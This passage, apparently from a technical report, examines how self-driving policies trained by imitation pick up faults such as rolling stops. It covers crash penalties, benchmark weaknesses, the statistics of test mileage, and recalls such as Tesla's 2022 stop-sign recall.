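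They also added penalties for outcomes that people avoid. For one future moment, write *B*(*x*, *y*) for the network's probability that its own car will cover the point (*x*, *y*) of the drawing, and let *O*(*x*, *y*) be 1 where another road user is and 0 elsewhere. The collision penalty is the average of

*B*(*x*, *y*) × *O*(*x*, *y*)

over the whole drawing. It is zero if the planned path keeps clear of everyone. A second penalty works the same way for areas that are not road.

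The penalties depend on the artificial paths. Nobody crashed in the original recordings, so a network that roughly follows them hardly ever incurs a penalty and learns little from the penalties. Some of the artificial paths run through other cars or over the kerb, so following them incurs penalties that the network can learn from. But the copying term still rewards the network for following those paths, so the researchers switched it off for a random half of the examples.

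The researchers compared five versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. When the car had to pass a parked vehicle, every version except the full one collided about half the time. The full version collided in 10% of the runs, and some of those began at speeds that left little room to avoid the parked vehicle. When the car started off-centre before a bend, plain cloning never recovered. With only the bent paths added, the car recovered in half the runs, and versions that also had the penalties and a weaker copying term recovered every time.

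A version that merely gave copying less weight was better at following a slow car than the full version, which tried to pass in the two hardest variations and grazed the edge of the road. Twenty runs per situation are enough to show that plain cloning is fragile, but too few to rank the better versions.

Waymo then ran the full version on a real car in place of the usual planner. Bansal and colleagues published videos in which the car handles stop signs and turns, and drives for long periods without drifting, but they did not report the number of kilometres or interventions. They judged the model not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

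Many of the errors in randomly bent paths are harmless. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) presents MPC-SafeGIL, a method that introduces dangerous errors instead. While an expert drives, software estimates at each moment which disturbance would bring the robot closest to an obstacle and adds it to the expert's command. The recordings therefore include many narrow escapes, and the training data keep the command the expert intended, without the added disturbance.

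With a simulated four-legged robot, aimed disturbances reduced collisions but random noise didn't. Raising the disturbances' maximum strength from 30% to 70% of the robot's command range cut the collision rate from 37% to 19%. Disturbances that are too strong make the results worse, because the expert can no longer escape and has nothing useful to demonstrate. On an unfamiliar track, a simulated racing car trained with aimed disturbances covered 68 metres on average before it crashed or finished the lap, compared with 26 metres after plain cloning. A small real quadrotor completed 9 of 12 flights through obstacles after training with aimed disturbances, and 3 after plain cloning.

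The cloned quadrotor had a fault similar to the inertia problem. It backed away from an obstacle correctly but kept flying backwards when a gap opened in front of it, because the expert had rarely flown backwards in the recordings.

Qiu and colleagues also fitted the racing car with a safety filter, a program that takes control when it predicts a crash within the next 50 steps. The policy trained on narrow escapes crashed less often without the filter than the plain clone did with it. The filter could do little once the clone had pointed the car at the kerb at high speed. An automatic fallback on the road has the same limitation, because it must start from whatever situation the policy has created.

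### When the teacher sees more than the learner

People drive by what they see and hear, while the car has to learn from what its sensors recorded. This difference causes the imitation gap. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) begins by demonstrating it in a small maze. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. The learner sees only nearby squares, so it would have to search, but it never learns to because the teacher never searched. Training by trial and error, with a reward for reaching the goal, does teach it to search.

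The researchers then trained driving policies on about 150,000 nine-second scenes from Waymo's published recordings of human driving. One policy received everything the sensors had recorded. Five others received a degraded view, such as only what lay within 4 metres or a scene with vehicles randomly deleted. The researchers trained each policy once with cloning alone and once with cloning plus reinforcement learning, in which the policy drives in the simulator and loses a point for every moment it overlaps another vehicle or leaves the road.

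The penalties helped in every case, but usually only slightly. With the full view, the share of scenes with a collision fell from 22.2% to 21.2%, and the share in which the car left the road fell from 7.8% to 6.7%. With a view of 4 metres, road departures fell from 7.2% to 4.3%, while collisions stayed at about 24%. In scenes that the researchers watched, the penalised policies braked hard as soon as something came into view, whereas the human drivers had slowed early and gently. None of the recordings showed this kind of hard braking, which is sensible when a driver can't see far.

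These numbers are weak evidence about how much the gap matters on a real car. The cloned policy collided in 24.3% of scenes with the short view and 22.2% with the full one, which suggests that it made little use of distant information even when it had it. A driver who could see only 4 metres ahead should be nearly helpless at 50 km/h, because the car covers that distance in 0.3 seconds. Reinforcement learning also lets a policy practise from positions its own mistakes have put it in, which would help even if the car and the driver perceived the same things.

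Nguyen and colleagues focused on the teacher. The usual teacher in CARLA is a program that reads the simulator's internal data, so it has the exact position and speed of every road user, including a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. When it brakes for that pedestrian, the student's cameras show an empty road, so the student has nothing to connect the braking to. The program can also drive through gaps that are safe only for a driver who knows the other car's exact speed.

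The researchers rewrote the teacher so that it ignored road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. They made it slow down at night and in heavy rain, brake for visible hazards nearby even when it predicted no collision, and leave more room for oncoming traffic when turning across it. Then they trained the same network on the same amount of data from the new teacher. The student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes of about 150 metres each. The two teachers drove about equally well, so the student improved because the new demonstrations were easier to follow, not because the new teacher was more skilful.

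With the changes to the target points, more data and more sensors, the final system scored 62 on Longest6 v2, compared with 73 for the teacher. It still did very poorly on unfamiliar roads. On 12-kilometre routes in a town absent from its training data, its distance-adjusted score was 4.0, compared with 58.5 for the older program that had full information about its surroundings.

A developer can restrict a program's inputs but not what a human driver sees. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with human demonstrations. A company could perhaps remove clips in which the driver reacted to something the sensors missed, but it would first have to identify those clips.

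The gap is probably widest when the demonstrations are the paths of other vehicles, because the recording car can't capture what their drivers saw. *Learning from All Vehicles* (Chen and Krähenbühl, 2022) trained a CARLA policy on the paths of the recording car and all the vehicles around it. The system first converts the sensor data into a description of the scene that doesn't depend on the viewpoint, so the policy can learn each vehicle's path as if it had been driving that vehicle.

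*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the system's published results on CARLA's public leaderboard. The system completed 94% of the route length, with an average infraction factor of 0.64. A single collision with another vehicle multiplies that factor by 0.60, so the average loss was slightly less than the penalty for one such collision per route. InterFuser, a 2023 system, completed less of the route (88%) but had a better infraction factor (0.84). The leaderboard compares complete systems, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the extra tracks. Also, a program drives the other cars in CARLA, whereas tracks from public roads would include other drivers' rolling stops.

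### Putting a price on crashes

A copying objective penalises a harmless error as much as a dangerous one of the same size. Suppose a recorded driver stops 2 metres behind a lorry. Squared error gives the same penalty to a path that ends 4 metres behind the lorry and one that ends at its bumper, because both are 2 metres off. Researchers have therefore extended the copying objective with explicit penalties for danger.

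Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. The policy drove through these scenes in a simulator while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. It maximised a weighted sum of two terms, one that rewarded similarity to the recorded driver and one that fell as the car came close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. The first term was meant to teach normal driving from the many examples available, and the second to guide the car in situations where examples are rare.

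A separate model ranked the scenes by how likely they were to end in a collision or near miss. The table gives results for policies trained on the most difficult tenth of scenes. A failure is any scene in which the car hit something or left the road. MGAIL is a form of imitation in which the policy also practises in the simulator, which already reduces some of the compounding errors of plain cloning.

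| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Penalties only, no copying | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Copying plus penalties | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL and 55% fewer than plain cloning, but across all scenes it did slightly worse than MGAIL. It also covered less distance, which gave it fewer chances to hit anything, so some of the improvement may be due to caution. A small extra reward for progress restored much of the distance without making the car markedly less safe.

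The penalty does not cover traffic laws. A car that rolls across an empty junction at 8 km/h loses no more points than one that stops, so its behaviour there still comes from the drivers it copied. In the 40 failures examined for each method, the combined method had one collision after running a red light and seven after moving into the wrong lane or merging badly. MGAIL had two red-light collisions and none of the other kind.

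Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, work with planned paths instead of letting the policy practise. Their network assigns a probability to each of 8,192 typical human paths, four seconds long. A simulator called NAVSIM then scores each path as

*C* × *D* × (5*P* + 5*T* + 2*K*) / 12

where *C* stands for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, *D* for staying on the drivable area, *P* for progress, *T* for the time left before a possible collision, and *K* for comfort. Because the first two terms multiply everything else, a path that fails either one outright scores zero, however smooth it is.

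The network scored 82.5 out of 100 when trained only to resemble the human path. When trained only on the formula, it scored 87.2, but its rating for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 97.6 to 95.3 because it drove more aggressively. The recorded drivers evidently kept a kind of margin that the formula doesn't capture. Training on both raised the score to 88.8 and the collision rating to 97.9.

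The last step was preference training, a method borrowed from language models. The software samples 1,024 paths from the policy and forms a pair. The preferred path *w* is the one with the best combined score for safety and similarity to the human driver. The rejected path *l* is the one nearest to the human path among those that scored below 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for safety. Training then minimises

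−log σ(β[log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*))])

where π₀ is the policy before this step, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The expression shrinks as the policy makes *w* more likely and *l* less likely than they were under π₀. Each pair thus shows the network a path that looks human and is dangerous, which is the case that plain copying handles worst.

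This raised the overall score to 90.0 and the collision rating to 98.5. Part of that improvement is circular, because the same formula provided the training signal and the final score. The formula also has no term for stop signs or red lights. When the policy drove by itself on Bench2Drive, it finished 30.6% of routes in time and without a violation, barely more than the 30.0% for TCP, an older method.

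Qu and colleagues' system penalises crash risk when it chooses what the car will do. It contains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen over the next 1.6 seconds if the car takes a given series of actions. Ten times a second, the system compares 135 such series and subtracts from each one's score a penalty that depends on the predicted chance of a collision.

The network needs examples of crashes to learn what one looks like, so the researchers ran half-trained driving programs in CARLA and recorded some 30,000 collisions, while an expert program noted at every step what the car should have done. They also scripted two mistakes. In one, the car brakes too late. In the other, which directly targets the inertia problem, it keeps the brake on after the light turns green, while the expert's label shows that it should go.

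They tested each version on 76 routes, three times each. The figures for collisions and violations are per 100 kilometres.

| Version | Collisions with vehicles | Collisions with pedestrians | Red lights run | Stop signs run | Runs that ended with the car stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 27.9 | 19.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Planner without collision penalty | 31.7 | 20.6 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 7% |
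| Planner with collision penalty | 28.3 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 5% |
| The same, after further practice | 20.6 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 7% |
| Retrained with more staged pedestrian crashes | 16.0 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 11% |

Collisions with vehicles and pedestrians fell by more than half from the first row to the last. The penalty alone mainly reduced collisions with pedestrians, while most of the reduction in collisions with vehicles came from practice and better data. The final version still hit something about every 4.5 kilometres in CARLA's dense traffic.

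The columns for red lights and stop signs show that a system can commit more violations when it departs from its teacher. The clone, which had copied a program that mostly obeyed signals, ran one stop sign in 200 kilometres. The planner looked for actions that would score better and ran 16 times as many. The collision penalty covers only collisions. The planner's general reward does penalise violations, but the final version still ran more stop signs than the clone.

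Qu and colleagues also used their crash-filled data to train DreamerV3, an existing method that applies no such penalty when choosing an action. Its driving score was about the same, and it hit pedestrians less often, at 1.1 per 100 kilometres. The staged failures may therefore have contributed more than the penalty did.

The advantage shrank in a second simulator, MetaDrive, which replays real traffic. There, 18.6% of the method's ordinary runs ended in contact with another vehicle, compared with 20.6% for plain cloning. Three other methods, which train on scenes chosen or generated to be dangerous, had rates of 15% to 16%.

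### Teachers that are programs

In the CARLA experiments, software did the driving that the policies learned to copy. Codevilla and colleagues designed their software teacher to obey every traffic rule because they wanted to see how cloning fails even when the demonstrations are good. It holds the centre of its lane at 35 km/h, slows to about 15 km/h for turns, and never changes lanes or overtakes. It also never makes a rolling stop, so a policy can't learn that habit from it. These experiments are therefore good evidence about errors that arise in copying, such as shortcuts and missing recoveries, but hardly any evidence about human habits.

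A program can also give the learner bad examples. In the racing experiment by Qiu and colleagues, DAgger, a method in which the expert corrects the learner's mistakes, did worse than plain cloning. The expert was a simple program that steered towards the nearest point on a planned line. Its corrections were sensible near that line but erratic and aggressive when the learner had strayed from it.

ChauffeurNet, IGDrivSim, DriveDPO and "Imitation Is Not Enough" used recordings of human drivers, so their policies could have picked up human faults. But the last three counted mainly collisions and departures from the road, in scenes of ten seconds or less. ChauffeurNet tested stop signs in 20 scenes and reports that every version of its policy worked well, but it doesn't give the speed at which the cars crossed the line. None of the four compared how often the policy rolled through stop signs with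 how often the recorded drivers did, which would directly test whether the car learns the habit from them.

Replayed traffic also distorts the results because recorded cars can't react. Of the 40 failures examined for Waymo's combined method, 15 were collisions in which a replayed vehicle hit the policy's car after that car had left the recorded driver's path. On a real road, most drivers would have braked. The same effect can make a policy learn the wrong behaviour. Qu and colleagues built their system so that braking harder never raises the predicted risk of a crash, but they had to drop that rule for practice in MetaDrive, where unresponsive traffic may hit a slowing car from behind.

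Simulators also leave out physical details that determine whether a vehicle gets past an obstacle. The cloned quadrotor flew safely in 41% of simulated runs and in 25% of real runs, of which there were only 12. After one real crash, Qiu and colleagues restarted the simulator from the position just before impact, with the same policy in control, and the simulated quadrotor avoided the obstacle.

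## Tests before release and what they can miss

Before releasing driving software, engineers compare it with recordings, let it drive in simulators and try it on roads with a safety driver. An unsafe learned manoeuvre can pass all these tests if the scoring treats it as good driving, as often happens with rolling stops, or if the situation that triggers it is so rare that it never comes up in testing.

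### How a rolling stop passes

In the cheapest test, called open-loop, engineers feed the policy sensor recordings that they kept out of training and measure how far its planned path is from the path the driver took. The car never acts on the plan. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses common open-loop measures, including the distance between the planned and actual positions three seconds ahead, and the miss rate, which is the share of plans that end more than 2 metres from where the driver was.

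A driver 2 metres short of a stop line rolls on at 8 km/h and is 4.7 metres past it three seconds later. A policy that plans the same roll has an error of zero, while one that plans to brake gently and wait at the line is 4.7 metres off, which the test counts as a miss. If nearly all the recorded drivers roll, a developer who picks the version with the lowest error will pick one that rolls too.

In an extreme case, Kieto (2026, *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*) trained a small network on 3.3 hours of driving by the CARLA simulator's autopilot, which ignored traffic lights and signs. On held-out moments from the same recordings, the network's average steering error was 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1. This test could not have shown that the network never learned to stop at red lights, because the autopilot hadn't stopped either. The network then drove for hours without a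 collision, but it was alone on the road, and Kieto only watched these runs and didn't measure performance. Kieto treats low error on recordings as necessary but not sufficient for driving well.

### Low error on recordings, poor driving

Researchers have long known that a system's score on recorded drives is a weak guide to how well it drives. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reported that even the best of these open-loop measures only loosely predicted driving performance. Later results showed an even weaker link. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recalls that the method that came first on recordings in a 2023 contest performed poorly when it had to drive. On nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, a small network given only the car's own motion and no view of the road matched the best systems.

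Wang and colleagues also compared the published results of seven newer systems. UniAD, a much-cited end-to-end network, had the lowest error on recordings but the second-worst driving score in simulation. The system with the largest error also drove worst, and *DriveE2E* (2025) found the same pattern with other simulated roads. Open-loop tests may therefore be good enough to identify bad systems, but they rank the better ones poorly.

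Naumann and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, trained a simple camera-based network on amounts of human driving that ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours. The error on recordings kept falling as the data increased, down to 0.91 metres at three seconds. They then tested several versions in a simulator, on two highway scenarios with hardly any traffic, and measured how far the car drove before it left the road. The distance grew until the training data reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 kilometre. Neither larger planning networks nor altering the training images to resemble the simulator's helped, though the difference between real and simulated images may still explain part of the plateau.

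*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Waymo's scaling report found closer agreement between the two kinds of test. According to Wang and colleagues, that agreement held within one family of designs but not across different families. A company comparing successive versions of its own network may therefore learn more from recordings than an outsider comparing rival systems.

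### What the main benchmarks penalise

Two public benchmarks now dominate research on end-to-end driving, and both are meant to score the driving itself rather than its resemblance to a person's. In NAVSIM, the policy receives real camera images once and outputs a four-second path, which the benchmark then simulates. The score combines safety, progress and comfort, using the same formula that DriveDPO trained on. Version 2 adds checks for red lights and driving direction. It also adds a second test, which uses computer-generated views from near where the first path could have ended.

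In Bench2Drive, the policy drives in the CARLA simulator and receives new images after every step. Each of the 220 short routes contains one hazardous situation. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that the towns in these routes are also in the training data. Bench2Drive reports CARLA's driving score and a success rate, which counts only routes without violations.

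| Benchmark | Traffic rules it scores | Leading camera-based scores in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | None, apart from at-fault collisions and leaving the road | About 94 of 100; the human drivers score 94.8 |
| NAVSIM v2, hard two-stage test | Red lights, driving direction | 47 to 48 of 100 |
| Bench2Drive | Red lights, stop signs | Driving score of about 89, with 70% of routes free of violations |

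One policy, whose software teacher saw only what the student's cameras could see, has since reached a Bench2Drive driving score of 95.

Neither version of NAVSIM penalises a rolling stop, and a car that stops fully may even lose points for progress because it covers less ground in four seconds. Bench2Drive penalises the violation, but only lightly. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, running a stop sign multiplies a route's score by 0.80, running a red light by 0.70 and hitting a pedestrian by 0.50. The newer formula in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* also gives 0.80 for running a single stop sign. A policy that ran a stop sign on one route in ten and otherwise drove perfectly would still average 98 out of 100.

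NAVSIM v2 also excuses some violations that it does check. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* that the score ignores a penalty if the human driver committed the same violation in the same scene. They had good reason for this rule, because people sometimes cross into the opposite lane to get round an obstacle, and labels can be wrong. But the rule applies equally to a driver who passes a parked van and one who runs a red light. According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), a car fails the traffic-light check if it crosses the stop line on red. *DriveWLA* (October 2026) reports that the official evaluator resets that check to a full mark whenever the human failed it.

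Two studies have examined how well these scores predict driving. Cao and colleagues ran 83 planning programs through their two-stage test and a closed-loop simulator. Scores on the two-stage test explained about 80% of the variation in simulator scores, compared with 70% for a single-stage test. Cao and colleagues had to leave out the traffic-light check because the simulator had no equivalent, so the result doesn't show whether the test predicts how programs behave at red lights. Wang and colleagues compared eight systems with published results on both NAVSIM v1 and Bench2Drive and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two benchmarks. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress term alone and only 0.45 for the collision term. One very cautious system came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. With only eight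 systems, one unusual result can change these figures considerably.

### What a high score leaves untested

In *Driving on Memory*, Bosch researchers Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested whether a planner needs live information about traffic to do well on these benchmarks. They replaced a strong camera-based planner's view of the scene with stored data from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. The data could convey the lanes and the usual traffic, but not the cars present or the colour of the traffic light at that moment. The planner also received the car's speed, acceleration and next turn.

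A planner without cameras scored 91.1 on NAVSIM v1, compared with 93.7 with cameras. The gap was small mostly because the test is short. If the human driver was already braking for a red light when the scene began, the planner could continue braking without seeing the light. It also drove cautiously where traffic was usually dense, and little can go wrong in four seconds of slow driving. On Bench2Drive, where every scenario starts from a standstill and the car has to keep reacting, the same planner scored 34.7, compared with 61.0 with cameras. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) found that planners with direct access to the state of the scene scored about 88 on NAVSIM, only four points above the best camera-based system in its comparison.

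Bench2Drive also has faults. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 18 km/h and steers towards the next point on the route. On a commonly used subset of ten routes it scored 48.6, close to the scores of two well-known networks, UniAD (53.4) and VAD (52.4). The researchers traced part of this result to the benchmark's controller, which often replaced a network's steering with steering towards the route. When they switched that off, UniAD fell to 19.8 while VAD hardly changed. A closed-loop test is meant to show whether a policy can recover from its own steering errors, but this controller had been correcting them.

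*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) shows the largest gap between driving scores and lawful driving. It uses automatic checks for 34 traffic signs and situations where breaking each rule would give the planner an advantage, for instance because a prohibited street is the shortest way to the destination. Standard planners obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases, and the planner with the highest conventional driving score had the lowest result.

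The planners' inputs did not include sign information, so the result shows that ordinary scores failed to reveal a large omission, not that the planners detected the signs and disregarded them. When the researchers supplied the signs to one imitation-trained planner and retrained it on examples that obeyed them, its result rose from 5.9% to 72.3%.

Separate figures for each traffic rule are more informative than an overall score. On the Bench2Drive routes that test signs and lights, UniAD scored 14 out of 100 and VAD scored 19. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that adding explicit checks for traffic lights and stop signs raised these scores to 55 and 68. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) found that, on a set of long routes, one network ran 1.54 stop signs per kilometre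 and two others ran none.

Even a perfect result on Bench2Drive would cover only about 33 kilometres of driving, in a simulator.

### The rule of three

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at an unknown rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *N* miles without one is (1 − *r*) to the power *N*, which for a small *r* is almost exactly e to the power −*rN*. If *r* is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be an unlikely stroke of luck. The boundary lies where

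e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *rN* = ln 20 ≈ 3.

After *N* miles without an event, the 95% upper limit on the event rate per mile is about 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to routes. A policy that completed all 220 Bench2Drive routes without a violation could still fail on up to 3/220, or 1.4%, of similar routes.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their benchmark for human driving as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To bring the upper limit down to that rate, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years. At the 2024 US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement falls to 250 million miles.

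That is the best case, with no deaths. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to 4.74 and the requirement at RAND's rate to 435 million miles. Even a fleet that meets the target has shown only that it is probably no worse than the average for human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not supply the evidence before release. Waymo's fleet has since driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, but much of that was service to the public, which can't count as testing before release.

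The calculation also assumes that the same system drove every mile. Retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations the developers didn't mean to affect, and one Waymo release changed how its cars behaved at school buses. Strictly, the count of miles restarts with each version. If a fleet drives 5 million miles on one version without a death before replacing it, the upper limit on that version's death rate is 60 per 100 million miles, about 55 times RAND's figure for human drivers.

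Miles driven by earlier software versions still provide some evidence about a new version's safety, because successive versions resemble each other. To quantify that evidence, a developer would have to know how similarly the two versions behave in the rare situations that kill people, and few of those situations occur in the miles driven. Minor crashes are common enough to compare versions using data from each version's own time on the road, but the developer must then assume that a version with fewer minor crashes also has fewer fatal ones.

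### Looking inside the network

If test miles accumulate too slowly, engineers can try to examine the driving network directly. They can train a probe, a small model that extracts specific information from the network's internal numbers, such as where the car ahead will be in two seconds. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* uses this kind of method to connect errors in a network's predictions about other road users with errors in its own planned path.

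A probe can find information that the policy doesn't use. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues probed UniAD, they noticed that it perceived and predicted traffic well, but its path planner made little use of the results. An engineer who found "stop sign ahead" inside such a network might wrongly conclude that this information makes the car brake.

Changing the input and watching the behaviour reveals more. Smirnova and colleagues hid the identity of the signs from their retrained planner but left the plates in place as unidentified objects. Compliance fell from 90% to 29%, so the planner had been using the signs. At pedestrian crossings, compliance stayed at 100% because the road markings and the people waiting were sufficient cues. An engineer could use the same method to expose a policy that stops only for crossing traffic, by removing the stop sign from a simulated junction and checking whether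 the car's speed at the line changes. But an engineer can test only one question with each experiment, and someone has to think of that question first.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Testers can stage dangerous situations in a simulator instead of waiting for them to happen, so they learn far more per mile than from ordinary driving. Löwens and colleagues tested a camera-based planner in a realistic simulator, where it scored 88 on 14 ordinary scenes and 54 on 21 safety tests with extra road users inserted.

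The search tests only the situations its designers include. Cao and colleagues generate new starting positions up to 2 metres to either side of the human's path, but discard any that already break a rule, so a policy can do well without showing that it can get back from the wrong side of the road. The designers also have to define failure, and a program that looks only for collisions will miss thousands of rolling stops at empty junctions. The number of failures found doesn't give a crash rate unless the developer knows how often each staged situation occurs on real roads.

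### Running new software silently

A carmaker with a large fleet can install new software that receives the sensor data and plans a path but does not control the car. Engineers often call this shadow mode. The customer or the older software drives, and the car uploads moments when the new software would have acted very differently. This tests the new software in real weather, roadworks and odd situations that no simulator designer would have invented, without any extra risk to anyone.

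This method is good at finding unnecessary braking. If the new software would have braked hard and the customer drove on without trouble, the software was probably reacting to nothing. But this is still an open-loop test, though on a huge scale. The customer keeps the car on course, so the test never shows what would follow from the software's own errors. If the customer and the software would both have rolled through a stop sign, there is no disagreement to upload. And if the customer waited at a junction where the software would have pulled out, no one can tell whether the approaching car would have slowed.

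### Counting interventions

Once the software is in control, developers and outsiders often count the miles between interventions by the person supervising it. In figures that Tesla owners submitted to a volunteer website, version 13.2 of Full Self-Driving averaged 724 highway miles per critical intervention, up from 85 for the various builds of version 12.5. In January 2025, Elon Musk called this "what exponential improvement looks like."

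Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing*, lists several problems with that reading. In cities, miles per intervention had risen only from 21 to 40. The improvement also looked much more gradual without the builds that predated Tesla's switch to a single neural network for highway driving. The newest software ran only on cars with the latest computer, and Tesla had never released its own figures. For comparison, Waymo had last reported 17,311 miles per intervention, for 2023, but its supervisors were trained employees.

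Intervention counts like these can show a trend if the drivers, roads and definitions stay the same. They can't be converted into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many of the interventions prevented a crash. At RAND's rate, people drive about 92 million miles per death, so even if a system went 100 times further between interventions than version 13.2 did, we could still learn nothing about fatal crashes from the count. The count also depends on the supervisor's standards, since a driver who normally rolls through stop signs has little reason to intervene when the car does it.

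### Do simulation and staged release fill the gaps?

Developers argue that these methods make up for one another's weaknesses. A simulator can run a new version through every difficult scene in the company's records within hours, so old miles remain somewhat useful as test cases even after the software changes. The company can then release the version to employees or a small share of its cars, watch for problems, and widen the release in steps. On this view, the developer doesn't need 275 million miles before the first customer gets the software, because few people are exposed to it while there is still little evidence about its safety.

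Releasing a new version to a limited number of cars first works well for catching faults that are frequent and easy to notice. Suppose 1,000 cars receive the version and each drives 30 miles a day for two weeks, for a total of 420,000 miles. A fault that occurs once every 10,000 miles will appear about 42 times, and the company can withdraw the version before most customers have it.

Rolling stops would also turn up, in far greater numbers, but they rarely cause a crash, a complaint or an intervention, so more testing of the same kind won't flag them. A developer who wants to catch them has to write a check that compares the car's speed at each stop line with the law, and apply it to both simulated and real driving. This takes little work, and the results from TrafficSignBench suggest that retraining can then remove much of the problem.

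Rare faults are harder to catch. A fault that occurs once every million miles has only a 34% chance of appearing in those two weeks. Simulation may catch it first, but only if the scene is in the collection and the simulated road users behave realistically enough to trigger it. If both tests miss it and the version is released to a million cars, the fault will occur about 30 times a day, and each time the outcome will depend on the driver or on whatever automatic fallback the car has.

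## Recalls and investigations of cars on public roads

Some faults that a developer's tests miss are found on the road, through owners' complaints, school bus camera footage of passing cars, and the crash reports that companies must file. In the United States, much of this evidence reaches the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate a suspected defect and press a company to recall its cars. When a recall concerns faulty software, the company usually sends an over-the-air update and the cars stay in use.

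NHTSA's files are good evidence of what the cars did, but they rarely show why. Even if a car drove like a bad human driver, it may not have learned that behaviour from human driving.

### How to tell whether a car copied people

A bystander who sees a self-driving car roll through a stop sign at 8 km/h cannot tell from watching why it did so. A programmer may have written a rule that allows it. The car may have failed to detect the sign, or placed the stop line 2 metres too far ahead. The driving policy may have learned to roll through stop signs from the recorded drivers, or it may have learned to stop only for crossing traffic, a shortcut that none of those drivers used.

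To attribute a rolling stop to copying human drivers, an investigator would need to establish that the learned policy chose it, rather than a hand-written rule or a remote worker. The investigator would also need to confirm that the car's logs record correct detection of the stop sign and stop line, and that the drivers in the training recordings roll through similar junctions about as often as the car does. Even then, the match could be a coincidence. The developer can get the strongest evidence by removing the rolling stops from the recordings, retraining the network with nothing else changed, and checking whether the car still rolls. Outsiders can't run that test because they have neither the recordings nor the network.

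When a self-driving car behaves like the vehicles around it, the resemblance can be misleading. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, drove past a stopped school bus, as did five other vehicles. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, reports that the Waymo had stopped first and moved off only after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active.

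### Stop signs: a programmed habit and a learned one

Tesla's 2022 recall is the easiest case to classify. It covered about 54,000 cars whose beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla's engineers had specified that the car could do this only if it detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, it had a clear enough view, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla switched the function off with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes that the function had caused.

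The engineers were presumably imitating how people drive, but the car was not. It followed a rule, and deleting the rule ended the behaviour.

*Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes an August 2023 live stream in which Musk and Elluswamy rode through Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of Tesla's FSD software. Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ in its control software and that version 12 had almost none, not even a line that made the car stop at a stop sign. At one junction the car slowed for the sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy said that, in the data Tesla had analysed, only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

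This is the closest thing to a public admission that a car had learned a bad habit from its recordings. If the policy had stopped properly after ordinary training, Tesla would have had no reason to train it specially to do so. But Musk did not say how often the car rolled before and after the change, which is what the retraining test would measure. He also did not say whether Tesla gave full stops extra weight, selected suitable clips or made artificial ones.

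The roll in the live stream is weaker evidence. The special training may not have fully removed the habit, but the car could also have misjudged where the line was. One junction in a blurry phone video isn't enough to tell which. Later in the same drive, the car nearly ran a red light, and Musk intervened.

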